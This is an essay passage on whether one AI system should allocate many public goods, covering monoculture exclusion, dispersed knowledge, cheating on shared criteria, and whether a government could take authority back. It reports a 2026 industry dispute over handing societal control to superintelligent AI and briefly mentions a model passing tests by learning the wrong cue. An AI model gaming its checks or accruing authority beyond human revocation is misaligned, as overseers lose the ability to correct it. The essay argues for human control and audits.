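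Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken, at least for jobs. If nine employers each hire one of ten applicants, one applicant ends up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. Sharing one affects only who that is. The runner-up for the first job can get the second, because the winner is no longer applying. They add that a bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many.

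This reply depends on each person taking only one job, but a person who gets a flat stays in the queue for a kidney. Suppose 100 people each want five different goods, and there are 50 units of each. If one ranking decides who gets every good, the same 50 people get all five and the other 50 get nothing. If five unrelated rankings allocate the same 250 units, each person's chance of getting nothing is one in 32, so only about three people get nothing.

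A single allocator could prevent repeated exclusion most directly by lowering the priority of people who have already received something, which separate offices can't do without sharing records. But a girl would then have a worse chance of a school place because her mother had received a kidney, which is the carry-over between goods that Walzer objected to.

Creel and Hellman propose some randomness instead, as other philosophers have for single goods. If each service in the first example gave the good to a random fifth of the people it had refused, only about 10,700 of the 100,000 would still get nothing. To make room, each service would have to turn away about 2% of the other 900,000.

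Sharing one system can also make decisions worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that can each use their own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, both firms do best to choose the shared ranking, yet their hires are worse on average than if both had used their own. When the firms rank candidates independently, one can hire a good candidate whom the other overlooked.

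It is unclear how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. Hedden and Raghavan suggest packaging many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

### Who knows what people need?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns particular times and places, and people reveal it only through their choices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

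Prices are a poor guide to need when some people are much richer than others, but choices can reveal what recipients know about their own needs even without real money. In 2005 the American food bank network now called Feeding America stopped assigning donated food centrally, because it had no good way to know what each food bank already had. Instead, it gave food banks artificial currency to bid with, and gave more to those with more poor people to feed. A food bank with plenty of potatoes could then save its currency for cereal.

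Better AI may weaken Hayek's argument. According to Amodei, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson replies to Hayek that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to have enough central data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei is less sure. He suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system, which people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way.

Brynjolfsson's examples help less than they seem to, because Walmart learns what people want by watching what they buy. An allocator that replaced those choices would lose that information. It could ask people what they need, and a language model can use answers that would never fit on a form. But people often don't know how much they want a flat until they have seen it, and they have a reason to exaggerate when their answer affects whether they get it. AI therefore seems to help more with processing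 dispersed knowledge than with collecting it. School assignment partly solves this problem, since a program assigns the places based on each family's own list of schools.

People who know the criteria also have a reason to cheat, and the reason is stronger when many goods depend on the same criteria. Suppose a false address costs $500 to arrange and raises a family's chance of getting a good worth $2,000 by ten percentage points. The expected gain is $200, which is less than the lie costs. If ten such goods depend on the same address, the expected gain rises to $2,000, well above the $500 cost.

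Separate systems are also unfair, because they reward people who have the resources to make many applications, as Hedden and Raghavan point out. A single allocator could also judge people on the average of several measures, so faking one would achieve little. Keeping the criteria secret would deter cheating too, but then nobody could challenge them.

### Could anyone take the power back?

Stanford's hospital had a fallback when its vaccine formula failed, and it replaced the formula the same evening. Amsterdam could also drop its welfare model after three months because it still had caseworkers who could do the job.

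After an AI has allocated many kinds of goods for ten years, a government might be unable to turn it off. Experienced housing officers would have retired without the government training replacements, and the paper forms and local waiting lists would be long out of date. South Africa's government has already told a court that it could not cope with going back to human decisions, and its system handles only one payment. Turning off a system that allocates many goods would interrupt all of them at once, so a legislature might never dare to do it, even if it kept the legal right.

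Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, objects to putting one AI in charge, even a well-behaved one. It compares Amodei's imagined AI, which decides what to reward in people, to a benevolent dictator. The post argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses, and that no person or AI should therefore have a monopoly on intelligence. It also questions whether a country could centralise control first and decentralise later.

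Having a single allocator for one good is sometimes useful. Fewer kidney patients get transplants when they are split among rival registries, and with a single national list, a liver can go to whoever needs it most. The case against a single allocator is much stronger when it allocates everything, because a person it treats badly then has nowhere else to go.

### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, this became a public quarrel among AI companies. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline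 Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expected rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but said, "It's not my preferred outcome."

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. It cited people familiar with internal discussions. According to Mills, supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical, just as it would make little sense to keep driving if self-driving cars were clearly safer.

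Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

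Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea", but his view of automating tasks was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans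 about human control without changing what they built. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The two sides agree in principle that AI should not govern, but it is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. Allocation is a good test of Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing. An AI that ranks people under a published rule is performing a task, but one that decides how much a year of waiting should count is governing. Broad authority to allocate goods includes such decisions, so it counts as the governing he rejects.

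The line is easy to cross by accident, however. Arkansas bought software to turn questionnaire answers into hours of care, which sounds like a task, but the software ended up setting the level of care for disabled people across the state. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because researchers can count crashes, which everyone agrees are bad, but no such count can settle a disagreement about whether Ines or Karl should get the liver.

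On 30 November OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its second principle, that AI developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, and dismisses the whole statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Even strict limits on capability would not prevent a government from giving too much authority to a simple program, as Australia's did with Robodebt.

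### Conditions for delegating

If a legislature still wanted some of the benefits, one condition would be a law that lists the goods the system may allocate and the facts it may pass from one service to another. This would let the hospital tell the housing office about a wheelchair but would bar a general priority score. The list would probably grow over time, since there will be a sensible reason for each new link between services. The legislature could adapt OpenAI's second principle and require proof that the system works safely for the goods it already handles before adding another.

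Separate systems for separate goods would reduce repeated exclusion, but buying them from ten companies would not be enough if they all rely on the same data. Creel and Hellman note that programs trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and that medical AI in the United States draws heavily on patients from three states. In the earlier example, suppose that 5% of people have an error in a central database that all ten programs use. All ten could then turn down the same 50,000 people, however different the programs are. The services would also need separate sources of information, which costs more and means that people fill in more forms.

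Expiry dates would require the legislature to decide every few years whether to renew the system's authority. If no other way of allocating the goods survives, renewal becomes a formality. The government could maintain an alternative by having people decide a random 5% of cases. If a service makes a million decisions a year and each takes a person 20 minutes, this would require about ten full-time staff. It would also let the government continually compare the system with human officials.

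Outside auditors would have to follow the same people across services, because checking each service alone would not show who had lost out in all of them. This requires linking records that were meant to be kept separate, so the auditors should probably use a sample with names removed. They should also test whether the system applies the rule it was given, because a model can pass its first tests by learning something else, as the program that read the ambulance scanner's label did. Auditors also need the power to stop a system, which Australia's ombudsman either lacked or did not use.

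A city government can be confident that it could revoke the AI's authority only if it regularly tests doing so. It could switch off the system for one service for a week each year and see whether its staff can cope, starting with housing, where a short delay does less harm than in a hospital. It would also have to own the records. Otherwise, if it cancelled the contract, it might no longer know who was waiting for a home.
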